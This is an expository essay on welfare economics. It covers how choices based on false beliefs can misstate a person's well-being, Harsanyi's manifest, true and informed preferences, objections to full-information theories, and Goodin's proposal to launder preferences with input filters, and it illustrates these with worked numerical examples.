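# Laundering mistaken choices in welfare economics

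## Choices, beliefs and preferences: how a purchase can go against what the buyer wants

Welfare economics studies how well off people are and whether taxes, rules and subsidies make them better or worse off. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so economists usually infer it from behavior. If a woman chooses one thing over another, they conclude that it is better for her. This inference can be wrong when her choice rests on a false belief. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to correct or exclude such choices, and the political theorist Robert Goodin called his version "laundering preferences." All of these proposals depend on some account of how choices, beliefs and preferences are related.

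### Revealed preference and utility

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. It began as an attempt to get rid of preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone, largely because economists thought utility was impossible to measure. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that sufficiently strict conditions on choice imply everything the older theory of preferences implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite record of choices, and a program meant to eliminate utility became a way to estimate it.

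Under the definition used in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone 2024), a person reveals a strict preference for x over y when she picks only x from the menu {x, y}, where a menu is the set of options open to her. Economists also want a single ranking of all the options such that, from every menu, she picks whatever ranks highest. Such a ranking exists exactly when her choices satisfy a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference.

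Schenone repeats an old example, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, of a diner who violates the axiom. The diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but chooses the steak when it also offers frogs' legs. No single ranking of the three dishes produces both choices, but the diner has a sensible reason for them. He takes frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen, where he is willing to risk raw beef. His tastes may well be the same both times, but his beliefs about the steak differ.

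When choices do fit a ranking, economists attach numbers to it and call them utilities. In the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Jill, who lists the alternatives on lined paper. She puts those she prefers on higher lines and those she is indifferent between on the same line. Any way of numbering the lines that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function for Jill. Utility in this sense marks an alternative's place on her list, and is not a kind of pleasure or something she pursues.

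Uncertainty calls for a little more. The usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reduces to a slogan, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, as the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* sets out, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

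EU(act) = Σ p(outcome, given the act) × u(outcome)

The sizes of the utilities now matter as well as their order, because we can't tell from a ranking alone whether a better chance of a cure is worth two more dollars. When economists use the rule to explain what a person does, they put in the probabilities she believes, which may differ from the true ones.

### Why economists treat choice as evidence of well-being

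The step from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her" needs an argument. The economist Douglas Bernheim lays out the standard one as three premises:

1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments.
3. Those preferences guide her choices: when she chooses, she seeks to benefit herself.

Suppose a policy will leave Norma with a salad for lunch instead of a sandwich. Whether that is good for her looks like a matter of opinion. Given the premises, an economist can instead ask a factual question, whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich. This substitution is what makes the approach attractive, and it is also why standard practice, as the economists Dalton and Ghosal put it, takes the preferences people reveal to be identical to the ones that represent their best interest.

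Bernheim offers two reasons for the first premise. One, from classical liberalism, is that it is Norma's life, so her view of it should count most. The other is that experience is private, so Norma knows how she feels and everyone else has to guess. He finds the second premise much less convincing. A person may be worried about money, pleased by a good wine and bothered by a mosquito bite all at once, and have no overall sensation of well-being until something forces her to weigh these against each other. On that view, she constructs her ranking when she needs it and may construct it differently next time. Bernheim thinks welfare economics can do without the second premise, provided economists accept that some comparisons will be inconclusive.

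Bernheim argues that people's choices are a better guide to what is good for them than their answers to questions about satisfaction. A person choosing for herself weighs up the parts of her life to pick the option that will do her the most good, which is what a government adviser wants to know. A person filling in a questionnaire has a different aim, and her answer depends on what she takes the words to mean. For example, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Answers on a scale can also mislead. Colostomy patients report being about as happy as other people, probably because they have come to use the middle of the scale for their new normal, yet many of them would pay large sums to have the operation reversed. These are decent reasons for ranking choice above questionnaires in general, but they do not show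 that any particular choice was well informed. Bernheim himself would use survey answers to help predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences.

The standard view is also ambiguous about how preferences relate to well-being. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, separates two positions. On the first, being well off consists in getting what you prefer. On the second, which he takes from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, preferences are only evidence of well-being, and they are reliable evidence if people seek their own benefit and are good judges of it. False beliefs weaken that evidence because misinformed people judge their own benefit badly. False beliefs also pose a problem for the first position, and Fumagalli defends a version of it on which only suitably informed preferences count. John Harsanyi's similar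 but more demanding notion of "true preferences" refers to those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly.

### Menus and frames

A person facing the same menu may choose differently when the setting changes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) write a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is a feature of the setting that can affect the choice but that the analyst assumes has no bearing on the person's well-being. They call d an ancillary condition, though most economists now call it a frame. Examples include the order of the options, a default, an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand and the time of day. C(X, d) denotes the options the person is willing to choose. Standard theory requires C(X, d) to be the same for every d, but much of behavioral economics consists of cases in which it changes with d.

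Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He may order a salad if asked at one in the afternoon, just after eating, but a sandwich if asked at four, when he is hungry. If Norman cares only about what he eats, the hour of ordering is a frame and his choices conflict. One could also say that he cares about when he orders. A sandwich ordered at one and a sandwich ordered at four would then be different goods, and his choices would not conflict.

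Including the circumstances of choosing in the description of the goods also removes most of the usefulness of Norman's choices. If a colleague has to order for him, the options become "a sandwich that the colleague orders" and "a salad that the colleague orders", and Norman has never chosen between those. Bernheim and Rangel therefore recommend leaving the circumstances out of the description, though they admit that different analysts may draw the line between goods and circumstances in different places. Their reason is partly practical, since without some such line nobody could learn anything about one choice from another.

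### Preferences over actions and preferences over outcomes

Buying a product is an action, and a shopper usually does it for the consequences, such as a meal or a good night's sleep. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists already respect the distinction between actions and consequences in practice, whatever they say about it. They treat a person's preferences among actions as depending on her preferences among the consequences and her beliefs about how likely each consequence is.

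Beck borrows an example from Francesco Guala in which Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but falsely believes that it is closed. An observer who infers from their choices that both prefer Bella Napoli is wrong about Tony. In another case, which Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado cream. It would be a mistake to treat this choice as a revealed preference and serve Sam wasabi next time.

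Hausman concludes that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the beliefs behind them. Likewise, inferring beliefs from behavior requires an assumption about what the person wants. Even Tony's statement "I believe that it's closed" is evidence of his belief only if he means to tell the truth. Beck points out that consumer theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that buyers have the relevant information about the goods. Beliefs then no longer have to be considered separately, and choice and preference look like the same thing.

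Thoma defends revealed preference by describing the menu as the chooser sees it. On that description, Tony chose from a menu that did not include Vesuvio, so he never rejected it. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent have then made different choices, and that an observer can't tell which choice a man has made by watching him sit down to eat. This seems right, at least for welfare economics. Thoma's proposal may rescue a definition of preference, but an economist who adopts it still has to find out what Tony believed.

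The idea that the fault in such cases lies in the belief is old. In *Rational Choice*, Sugden (1991) quotes David Hume's view that a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or when the means chosen to satisfy it will not work, and that even then it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable. Bernheim's modern version distinguishes direct judgments, which rank outcomes that a person wants for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which rank options as means to those outcomes. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. A red box holds apples and a yellow box holds pears, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, thinking it holds bananas. Nothing is wrong with her ranking of fruit, but by that ranking she has put the boxes in the wrong order, because she has a false belief about what the yellow one holds.

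### The headache pills

In this invented example, a shopper has a headache, and relief is worth $10 to her. The drugstore sells a branded pill for $5 and a generic for $3. Each works with probability 0.9. She is right about the branded pill but thinks the generic works with probability only 0.6. She cares only about relief and money, and she values a chance of relief at its probability times $10.

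| | Price | Chance of relief, as she believes | Expected net value, as she believes | True chance of relief | True expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | $5 | 0.9 | $9 − $5 = $4 | 0.9 | $9 − $5 = $4 |
| Generic | $3 | 0.6 | $6 − $3 = $3 | 0.9 | $9 − $3 = $6 |

She compares $4 with $3 and buys the brand. If she had known the facts, she would have compared $4 with $6 and bought the generic, so the false belief costs her $2. Her reasoning from her beliefs is sound, but the action she prefers is the wrong way to get the outcome she prefers. An economist who applied the three premises to her purchase would conclude that the brand is better for her.

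A second shopper knows that both pills work equally well but likes the brand, perhaps because she finds the familiar box reassuring or the coating easier to swallow. This is worth $3 to her on top of the relief, so the brand has a net value to her of $9 + $3 − $5 = $7, compared with $6 for the generic. She also buys the brand, and loses nothing by it. She would have made the same purchase if her liking for the brand were worth any amount over $2.

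Watching the two women choose at other prices does little to distinguish them. The first believes that the brand gives her $3 more in expected relief, and the second gets $3 worth of extra enjoyment from it, so when choosing between the two pills, each will buy the brand only if it costs no more than $3 extra. An economist who knew what relief was worth might be able to tell them apart by offering them the generic or nothing, because the first would pay at most $6 for it and the second up to $9. But if the second woman had a $3 dislike of unbranded pills instead of a $3 liking for the brand, she too would pay at most $6.

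In general, write q for the chance of relief that a shopper expects from the generic and t for the dollar value of her taste for the brand. She buys the brand when

10 × (0.9 − q) + t > 2

and the purchase reveals only that the sum on the left is larger than 2. A mixture will do as well. With q = 0.75 and t = 1 the sum is 2.5, so she buys the brand, and since the generic would really have given her $6 against the brand's $5, her error costs her $1.

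If the store stopped stocking the brand, the first shopper would be $2 better off and the second $1 worse off. The concept of frames doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because whether the name on the box is a frame or part of the good depends on whether the shopper cares about the name itself or only about what she infers from it. The receipts are identical, so an economist would need other evidence to tell which of the two women had bought the pills.

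## Harsanyi's manifest and true preferences

An economist who knew what each shopper believed would still need a rule for using that knowledge. Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist who defended utilitarianism, proposed judging a person's good by her true preferences. He did so in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", a 1977 essay that Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*.

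Utilitarians want people's lives to go as well as possible in total, but they disagree about what to add up. Hedonists add up pleasure and subtract pain. The philosopher G. E. Moore added up mental states he thought worthwhile in themselves, such as the enjoyment of art or friendship. Harsanyi rejects both views. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, he says, so the hedonists are wrong that people act only for their own pleasure. People also want many things besides Moore's mental states, and Harsanyi can't see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't. He adds up the satisfaction of preferences instead, because he accepts a principle he calls preference autonomy, which is that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

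This principle makes it hard to say that anyone wants the wrong thing. A hedonist can call a want irrational if its object will bring no pleasure, and Moore can if it will produce no worthwhile state of mind. Harsanyi has given up such standards, which come from outside the person's preferences. Yet he thinks it would be absurd to have as strong a duty to help people with their utterly unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. He therefore compares a person's preferences with one another. On his view, saying that a man wants something bad for him can only mean that what he is now trying to get conflicts with his own deeper preferences.

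Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behavior shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In his view, wants that fit her true preferences are rational, and only true preferences should count toward social utility.

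### The three corrections

Correcting a person's factual beliefs changes what they expect from each option. The first headache shopper, for example, learns that the generic works as well as the brand.

The correction for reasoning changes what a person concludes from the information she already has. Imagine a shopper who wants the lowest price per pill and will use all the pills she buys. She buys ten for $5 rather than twenty of the same pills for $9, because $5 is less than $9. She has every fact she needs but hasn't worked out the price per pill, so she pays 50 cents a pill instead of 45.

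The effect of correcting for state of mind is less clear. A man in a rage smashes a phone that he will miss within the hour. If the rage kept him from thinking about the consequences, calming him down improves his reasoning. If it made him want a smashed phone more than a working one, calming him down replaces one want with another, and we need a reason to call the calm want the true one. Norman raises the same problem. He orders a salad just after eating and a sandwich when he is hungry, though he has the facts both times. An analyst might say that a full stomach is more conducive to rational choice, but if her reason is that it leads him to the healthier lunch, she has reintroduced a standard from outside his preferences.

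### Replacing the beliefs

Only the correction for facts comes with a clear procedure. Harsanyi gives his definition in words, but expected utility turns this part of it into a formula. Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o to the person, b(o | a) the probability that she believes o has if she takes action a, and f(o | a) the probability that the full facts support. Her manifest preference is for the action with the highest value of

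Σ b(o | a) × u(o)

and her corrected preference is for the action with the highest value of

Σ f(o | a) × u(o)

The analyst keeps u, replaces b with f, recalculates the value of every action and picks the best. The person's own ranking of outcomes does not change, so this correction respects preference autonomy.

The first headache shopper has a manifest preference for the brand, but the swap puts the generic ahead, so her true preference is for the generic. The second shopper knows the facts, so b already equals f and her manifest preference is also her true one.

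A false belief doesn't always lead to a mistaken purchase. Suppose a third woman shares the first one's error about the generic and the second one's $3 liking for the brand. In the condition for buying the brand, 10 × (0.9 − q) + t > 2, correcting her belief q to 0.9 removes the first term and leaves t > 2, which still holds because her t is 3. Learning the facts lowers the most she would pay extra for the brand from $6 to $3, but the brand costs only $2 more than the generic, so she buys it either way.

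Taken literally, "all the relevant factual information" includes whether this pill will cure this headache this afternoon, so the probability would be either 1 or 0, not 0.9. In a later working paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi requires less. An observer can use only the best information she has, which may contain errors, and she must assign her own probabilities to what might happen.

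This makes the formula usable, but a person's true preferences now depend on who is judging them. Suppose a regulator wrongly believes that the generic works with probability 0.6, and a better-informed shopper buys it. The regulator compares $3 for the generic with $4 for the brand and concludes that she would really prefer the brand. Harsanyi accepts that observers with different information will give different answers. As he also notes, a person who applies the definition to herself, using her own best information, will find no gap between her actual and her corrected preferences, so she can't catch her own mistake until she learns something new.

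### From true to informed preferences

The formula holds u fixed, but the definition allows it to change, because true preferences are those a person would have if she knew the facts, and learning facts may change what she wants as well as what she does. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asked Harsanyi which kind of change he had in mind. Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles without telling him. Jones has chosen the wrong means, and correcting his belief fixes the mistake. By contrast, an adult may want artistic achievement for its own sake, but have acquired the desire because she misunderstood as a child what would please her parents. If Harsanyi would correct only cases like Jones's, Regan says, his theory is much less ambitious than it looks, because it must satisfy people's ultimate preferences however much ignorance contributed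 to them.

In the later paper, Harsanyi goes beyond Jones's case. He thinks that people's ends depend on factual assumptions, as their choice of means does. A listener who wants good music for its own sake may prefer one concert to another because she expects the music to be better, and she may be wrong. People also come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means. An engineering student learns mathematics for his calculations and ends up fascinated by it. Harsanyi calls this transmutation and thinks it can go wrong, as when people put making money or keeping fit at the center of their lives against their own informed preferences.

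The concert example still fits the formula if one describes the outcomes in enough detail, because the listener wants an evening of good music and has a false belief about where to find it. The student example doesn't fit, because he had no love of mathematics before he studied it. An analyst couldn't hold that preference fixed and would have to predict how he would change, and a different teacher might have changed him differently.

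Harsanyi also changed his terms and part of his definition. He now writes of "informed preferences", which are those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He calls actual preferences that disagree with them "mistaken". He drops the phrase about the best state of mind and handles the cases it covered in other ways.

With addiction, Harsanyi relies on the addict's considered judgment. If a man decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, then quitting is his informed preference even though he keeps giving in. If he decides with the same care to continue, that is his informed preference. The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a different test, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying a desire, and the desire counts as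 rational if it survives. Harsanyi objects that a craving might survive the test and the addict could still have good reason to try medication or hypnosis.

Harsanyi also refuses to count "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. He thinks John Rawls's imaginary man who spends his time counting blades of grass has a compulsion too. The more pointless and incomprehensible the behavior seems, he says, the more plausible it is that a psychological disturbance explains it. That may be a fair guess about causes, but it relies on an observer's judgment of what is pointless, and preference autonomy was supposed to keep the observer's values out.

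### Finding out what someone truly prefers

Nobody can watch a fully informed person choose, because there are none. Harsanyi admits in the original essay that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences and, even more so, about their true ones. The later paper calls informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. (Sugden goes further and denies that there are true preferences to be found.)

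One of Harsanyi's two indirect methods starts from the person's actual preferences and looks for a fact she doesn't know. Ron has pneumonia and wants medication B, unaware that B is useless against his type of pneumonia and that medication A is the best treatment. If A has important advantages by Ron's own standards and no significant disadvantages, we can fairly safely infer that he would want A once he knew. The same inference works for the first headache shopper, since the generic offers her equal relief for less money. It fails for the second shopper because the generic lacks the box she likes. The method therefore works only if the analyst knows everything the person cares about.

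The other method uses the preferences of knowledgeable people as evidence. If most people who have experienced some benefit value it highly, a person who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if she were better informed, unless something prevents her from enjoying it. This evidence is weaker because the method can miss differences in attitude. Harsanyi himself says that differences between people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes, since correct information is the same for everyone. If every pharmacist bought the generic, for example, an economist using this method might conclude that the second shopper was mistaken, when she simply has a taste that pharmacists don't share.

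Harsanyi does not think a choice may be overruled just because it is a mistake. In a democracy, he argues, people may be forced to stop damaging themselves only if their behavior would do them "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously harm innocent bystanders. Others may usually refuse to help, so they don't have to buy an alcoholic another drink, but they may not use force to stop him from drinking. On that view, a health service could decline to pay for the branded pill but could not ban it.

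### Why antisocial preferences do not count

Harsanyi holds that social utility should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive every correction. Better information need not remove them, since a sadist may know exactly how much his victim suffers. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, makes the same point about a desire to torture kittens, since it is hard to see why full and vivid information would have to extinguish it.

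Harsanyi argues that, for a utilitarian, our duties to other people come from general goodwill and human sympathy. No amount of goodwill toward one man can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious man remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. Harsanyi recognizes that this needs a fuller theory, which he leaves for another occasion. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

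The exclusion is consistent with a strict reading of preference autonomy, because that principle concerns what is good for an individual, not what society counts. Harsanyi can grant that hurting someone is good for the sadist and still give that good no weight. But he loses the simplicity of a theory on which social utility depends only on what people prefer, because a moral judgment now decides which preferences count. That judgment won't always be easy. An employee's anger at her boss might be resentment or a sense of justice, and she could feel either while knowing all the facts. In Goodin's terms, the exclusion is an input filter, a rule against counting certain preferences.

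Harsanyi later went further and excluded all "external" preferences from social utility, roughly those about how other people's lives go. This removes generous preferences along with malicious ones, but counting generous preferences can lead to unfair results. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) illustrates this with an example from Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago are to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it were otherwise going to waste, but she wants to split it evenly because that is fair. A planner who treats both wishes as statements of interest and splits the difference gives Iago three quarters. If Desdemona accepts the planner's method as what morality requires, she now prefers that division. Splitting the difference again gives Iago seven eighths, and further rounds bring him closer to getting the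 whole cake.

Sobel would let each informed person decide which of her concerns society should weigh, once she understands how it will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona would then submit her appetite for cake and leave fairness to the procedure. Sobel doubts that counting only a person's own well-being is enough, because someone may care more about saving 10,000 acres of rain forest than about an important boost to her career.

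### Objections to full-information accounts

Philosophers call theories like Harsanyi's full-information accounts of a person's good. Henry Sidgwick, Brandt, Rawls and Peter Railton have developed or endorsed versions. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, rejects these theories but calls it an undeniable part of their appeal that they make a person's good depend on her own motives, even if only those she would have in circumstances that will never arise.

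Regan asks why those hypothetical motives should count for more than the ones she has. If her true and observable preferences differ, satisfying the true ones may frustrate her actual desires. One might answer that people enjoy life more when they act on informed preferences. Regan replies that they may not, since deliberation may destroy preferences a person could have satisfied and leave her with ones she can't. The answer also makes enjoyment the test of which preferences to satisfy, but philosophers adopted preference theories because they thought enjoyment was not the only good.

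David Enoch presses a similar objection. It makes sense to change the battery in a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if a person's preferences make things good for her, it is unclear why they should be improved first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information shows her what each option would really be like. People testing ice cream cleanse their palates between flavors so that they taste each one properly, and nobody has to know in advance which flavor they ought to like. This seems a good answer where facts are concerned. The first headache shopper wanted a pill that worked better than the generic, and the store had no such pill. The answer is less convincing for Harsanyi's clause about state of mind. A calm person may see her options more accurately,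 but where emotion changes what she cares about, accuracy gives no reason to prefer her calm concerns to her emotional ones.

James Griffin raises another objection. He would love caviar if he had trained his palate, so a full-information account seems to imply that caviar is good for him now, although he wouldn't enjoy it. Railton avoids this by defining what is good for a person as what their informed self would want their actual, uninformed self to have. But Heathwood points out that an informed self might despise its ignorant counterpart and wish it ill. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent makes the theory circular, since it would then want whatever is good for the person. Harsanyi has a simpler reply, which is to include the eater's condition in the description of the outcome. Griffin's informed preference is then for eating caviar with a trained palate, and he has no informed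 preference for eating it with an untrained one.

Heathwood thinks a theory of well-being may not need informed preferences. Suppose a man craves a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. On this view, eating it is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires. We can conclude this without guessing what he would want if he were fully informed. The first shopper's purchase is also bad for her on this view. She wanted the brand only as a means to relief, so getting it has no value of its own, and she has $2 less to spend on other things she wants.

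The most radical objection is that a fully informed person would be too unlike the actual one to speak for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the authority of the informed self. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) reports Rosati's argument that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address her questions about what kind of person to be, and that she may hold an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, and that the informed self can take them into account.

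The damage this does depends on how much the person would have to learn. The first headache shopper needs to learn only one number, and she is recognizably the same woman afterwards. Harsanyi's example of Peter, a gifted young man who chooses a career in history over one in mathematics, is harder. An observer may reasonably say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, and could correct those beliefs as she would the shopper's. But Peter can't know what each career would be like without knowing what it is to have spent a lifetime in it, and either lifetime might change what he cares about.

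## Goodin's proposal to launder preferences before they are counted

Harsanyi refused to count malicious preferences because goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. That reason comes from outside the malicious person's own wants. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, tries to show that a person's own wants often provide a reason to exclude some of that person's preferences too. His proposal covers both false beliefs and malice, so it applies to the headache shopper and the sadist. He published an earlier version in 1986, so some replies to it are older than the 1995 text.

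### Perverse preferences and the turn to rights

If we judge policies only by how much utility people get, we can't distinguish a starving person's relief at being fed from a sadist's pleasure in hurting someone. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats an example from Amartya Sen. A government can raise a poor man's utility either by giving him some of a rich man's money or by letting him torture the rich man, which he would enjoy. Suppose the poor man's gain in utility is the same under both policies, and so is the rich man's loss. If only utility matters, the two policies are equally good.

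Some utilitarians answer that such cases don't arise. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that nobody's desire has to be extraordinarily intense, because with enough Nazis and few enough victims the total would favor the Nazis. He also mentions more ordinary cases, such as a close decision about immigration that the satisfaction of xenophobes might tip.

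Many philosophers turn to rights at this point, since a right can block a result however many people want it. Goodin thinks this is premature. It is hard to say what rights should protect. If they protect only actions that affect nobody else, they protect almost nothing. John Stuart Mill counted an action as private when it violates nobody's rights, but then privacy can't explain why people have those rights. Goodin finds it more plausible to base rights on respect for people as agents with projects of their own. But he says a government can show disrespect through its attitudes as well as its policies. If it weighs the majority's wish to see a minority humiliated, and only then lets a right block the result, it has already insulted the minority by treating that wish as a reason.

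Goodin also rejects Sen's conclusion that we need "nonutility information" to deal with such cases. Economists usually reduce a person's preferences to a ranking and ignore why she has them, what else she wants and how her wants relate to one another. Goodin argues that these ignored facts are still facts about her utility. A planner who uses them to set aside one of her preferences can therefore claim to be taking her preferences more seriously.

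### Input filters and output filters

A right is usually an output filter: it forbids certain results, whatever preferences support them. Goodin recommends input filters, which exclude some preferences before they are counted. Harsanyi's rule against counting malicious preferences is an example. The two kinds of filter can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a town has three plans for a piece of land. Plan A is a parking lot that would require evicting two families of newcomers, plan B is a park, and plan C is a noisy bus depot under the other newcomers' windows. Some residents dislike the newcomers and would enjoy seeing them lose out. The numbers are total utilities for the town, including the newcomers' losses.

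| Plan | Value without spite | Value from spite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: parking lot | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B: park | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C: bus depot | 9 | 4 | 13 |

With no filter, the town chooses A. If the newcomers have a right against eviction, A is ruled out and the town chooses C over B, by 13 to 12. The right protects the two families, but C wins only because of spite. If the town leaves spite out of the totals, A gets 10, B gets 12 and C gets 9, so the town chooses B.

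The town could also get the park with an output filter that bans the depot. But as Goodin notes, banning every option that might attract perverse preferences also stops people from choosing those options for decent reasons. If the town needed buses so badly that the depot was worth 13 without spite, the depot would be the best plan, and the ban would prevent it. An input filter, however, doesn't guarantee any particular result. If the park were worth only 9, the town would evict the two families even after removing spite from the totals. Goodin accepts output filters as a backup, in case the input filter misses a perverse preference.

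### Five grounds for laundering

Goodin gives five grounds for correcting or ignoring a preference, and he thinks all five are compatible with judging policies by what people want.

Goodin deals with false beliefs under the heading of protecting preferences from choices. People choose on incomplete information, fail to foresee what they will want later, or don't picture the alternatives vividly. They may also respond to how a question is framed, or try to avoid responsibility. Goodin cites psychologists who found that people will usually accept a worse outcome if they can disclaim responsibility for it. In these cases the choice is poor evidence of the preference, and a planner can correct the evidence without changing the preference. The first headache shopper bought the brand, but she wanted relief at the lowest price, so the planner would count her as favoring the generic. This ground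 does seem internal to the person's preferences, and it is much the same as Harsanyi's correction for facts.

Another ground for laundering is that people have preferences about their own preferences. If a gambler dearly wishes he had no desire to gamble, Goodin would count the wish and ignore the desire. The wish is the gambler's own, but it may be weaker than the desire, and a planner who went by strength alone would then count the desire more. Goodin concedes this in a note, and says that to favor the wish one must appeal to the person's self-image or to a difference between what he values and what merely moves him. That requires a view about which of a person's preferences represent him, and the view can give bad results. A man who grew up among bigots may wish he felt less sympathy for outsiders. A planner who treated him like the gambler would ignore his sympathy and count the bigotry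 he aspires to, unless some other ground excluded it.

Goodin also ignores preferences that conflict with deeper ones the person doesn't acknowledge. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes a driver who is fully and vividly aware of the risks but refuses to fasten his seat belt. Dworkin thinks it safe to predict that, given the driver's plans and commitments, we could find an inconsistency somewhere in his calculations. If so, his other wants justify ignoring his preference not to wear the belt. But a driver who has no dependents and hates the belt may have calculated correctly.

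Goodin applies the same reasoning to the sadist. He starts from Hegel's paradox of the master, who can get no satisfaction from being recognized by a slave he treats as a thing. Goodin says the sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's pleasures therefore imply a preference for policies that respect human dignity, even though he demands the opposite. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because the sadist may need society to recognize people's dignity in general and still consistently want an exception for his own victims. It also fails for someone who would enjoy kicking the dog just as much.

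People may also agree to exclude malicious and meddlesome preferences. In what Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance, people give up their wish to meddle in one another's lives on condition that everyone else does the same. Officials who hold someone to a bargain he actually made are respecting his own preferences. But Goodin also allows hypothetical bargains, and a secure majority may have no reason to make one. He admits that some "persistent minorities" have no forbearance to offer that the majority will ever need, and he thinks only moral principle can explain why majorities tolerate rules that protect these minorities.

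The remaining ground is the logic of adding up preferences, for which Goodin relies on Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. This ground is the least internal to the person because, as Goodin says, it lies in the process of social decision and not in the sadist's own preferences. Yet in the hardest case, it may be the only ground a planner has for excluding the preferences of a sadist who has consistent wants, is content to have them and has made no bargain.

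Chang supports laundering but thinks a theory is no longer utilitarian once the source of utility matters as well as the amount. It isn't even "welfarist" in Sen's sense, which requires social judgments to depend only on how much utility each person has. This is partly a dispute over words, since Goodin means more by utility than Sen does. But even if facts about a person's motives are facts about her utility, a planner still needs a reason to give malice no weight. Chang's reason is the liberal principle that the state owes everyone equal concern and respect.

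Both sides can appeal to that principle. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that counting preferences about how other people fare is a form of double counting, because a person's prospects then depend partly on how much others like him. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving such preferences out is undercounting and denies equal respect to the people who have them. Chang thinks Dworkin assumes what he is trying to prove. Chang would still exclude preferences about other people's lives, but he would count the moral preferences people have about their own. Otherwise, he says, a planner would have to treat an environmentalist's hours of recycling as a waste to be reduced.

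### How voters launder their own preferences

Goodin thinks much laundering happens without any planner, because people have several sets of preferences and apply different ones in different settings. Anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. The villagers came to care more about the community as the discussion went on.

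Goodin's explanation is partly that some arguments are unacceptable in public, and that people who think of themselves as citizens act on the preferences that suit the role. He also appeals to the small chance that any one vote will decide an election. Suppose a tax cut is worth $10,000 to a voter, and her chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her as a means of getting the tax cut:

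$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001

This kind of self-interest gives a person almost no reason to vote. But she can get satisfaction from doing what she thinks is right whether or not her side wins, so Goodin expects moral preferences to guide her vote. He cites evidence that voters who reelect politicians in good times are responding to the national economy rather than their own finances, though he notes that the researchers explained this differently.

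Goodin makes a similar point about the future. An individual has reason to value a later benefit less because she may die before it arrives. He reports that, by midcentury statistics, the risk of death justified a discount of about 0.4 percent a year for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 percent for an Indian of the same age. At those rates, a $100 benefit thirty years from now is worth about $89 today to the American and $53 to the Indian. Yet people vote for public projects that will produce hardly any benefit until long after they are dead.

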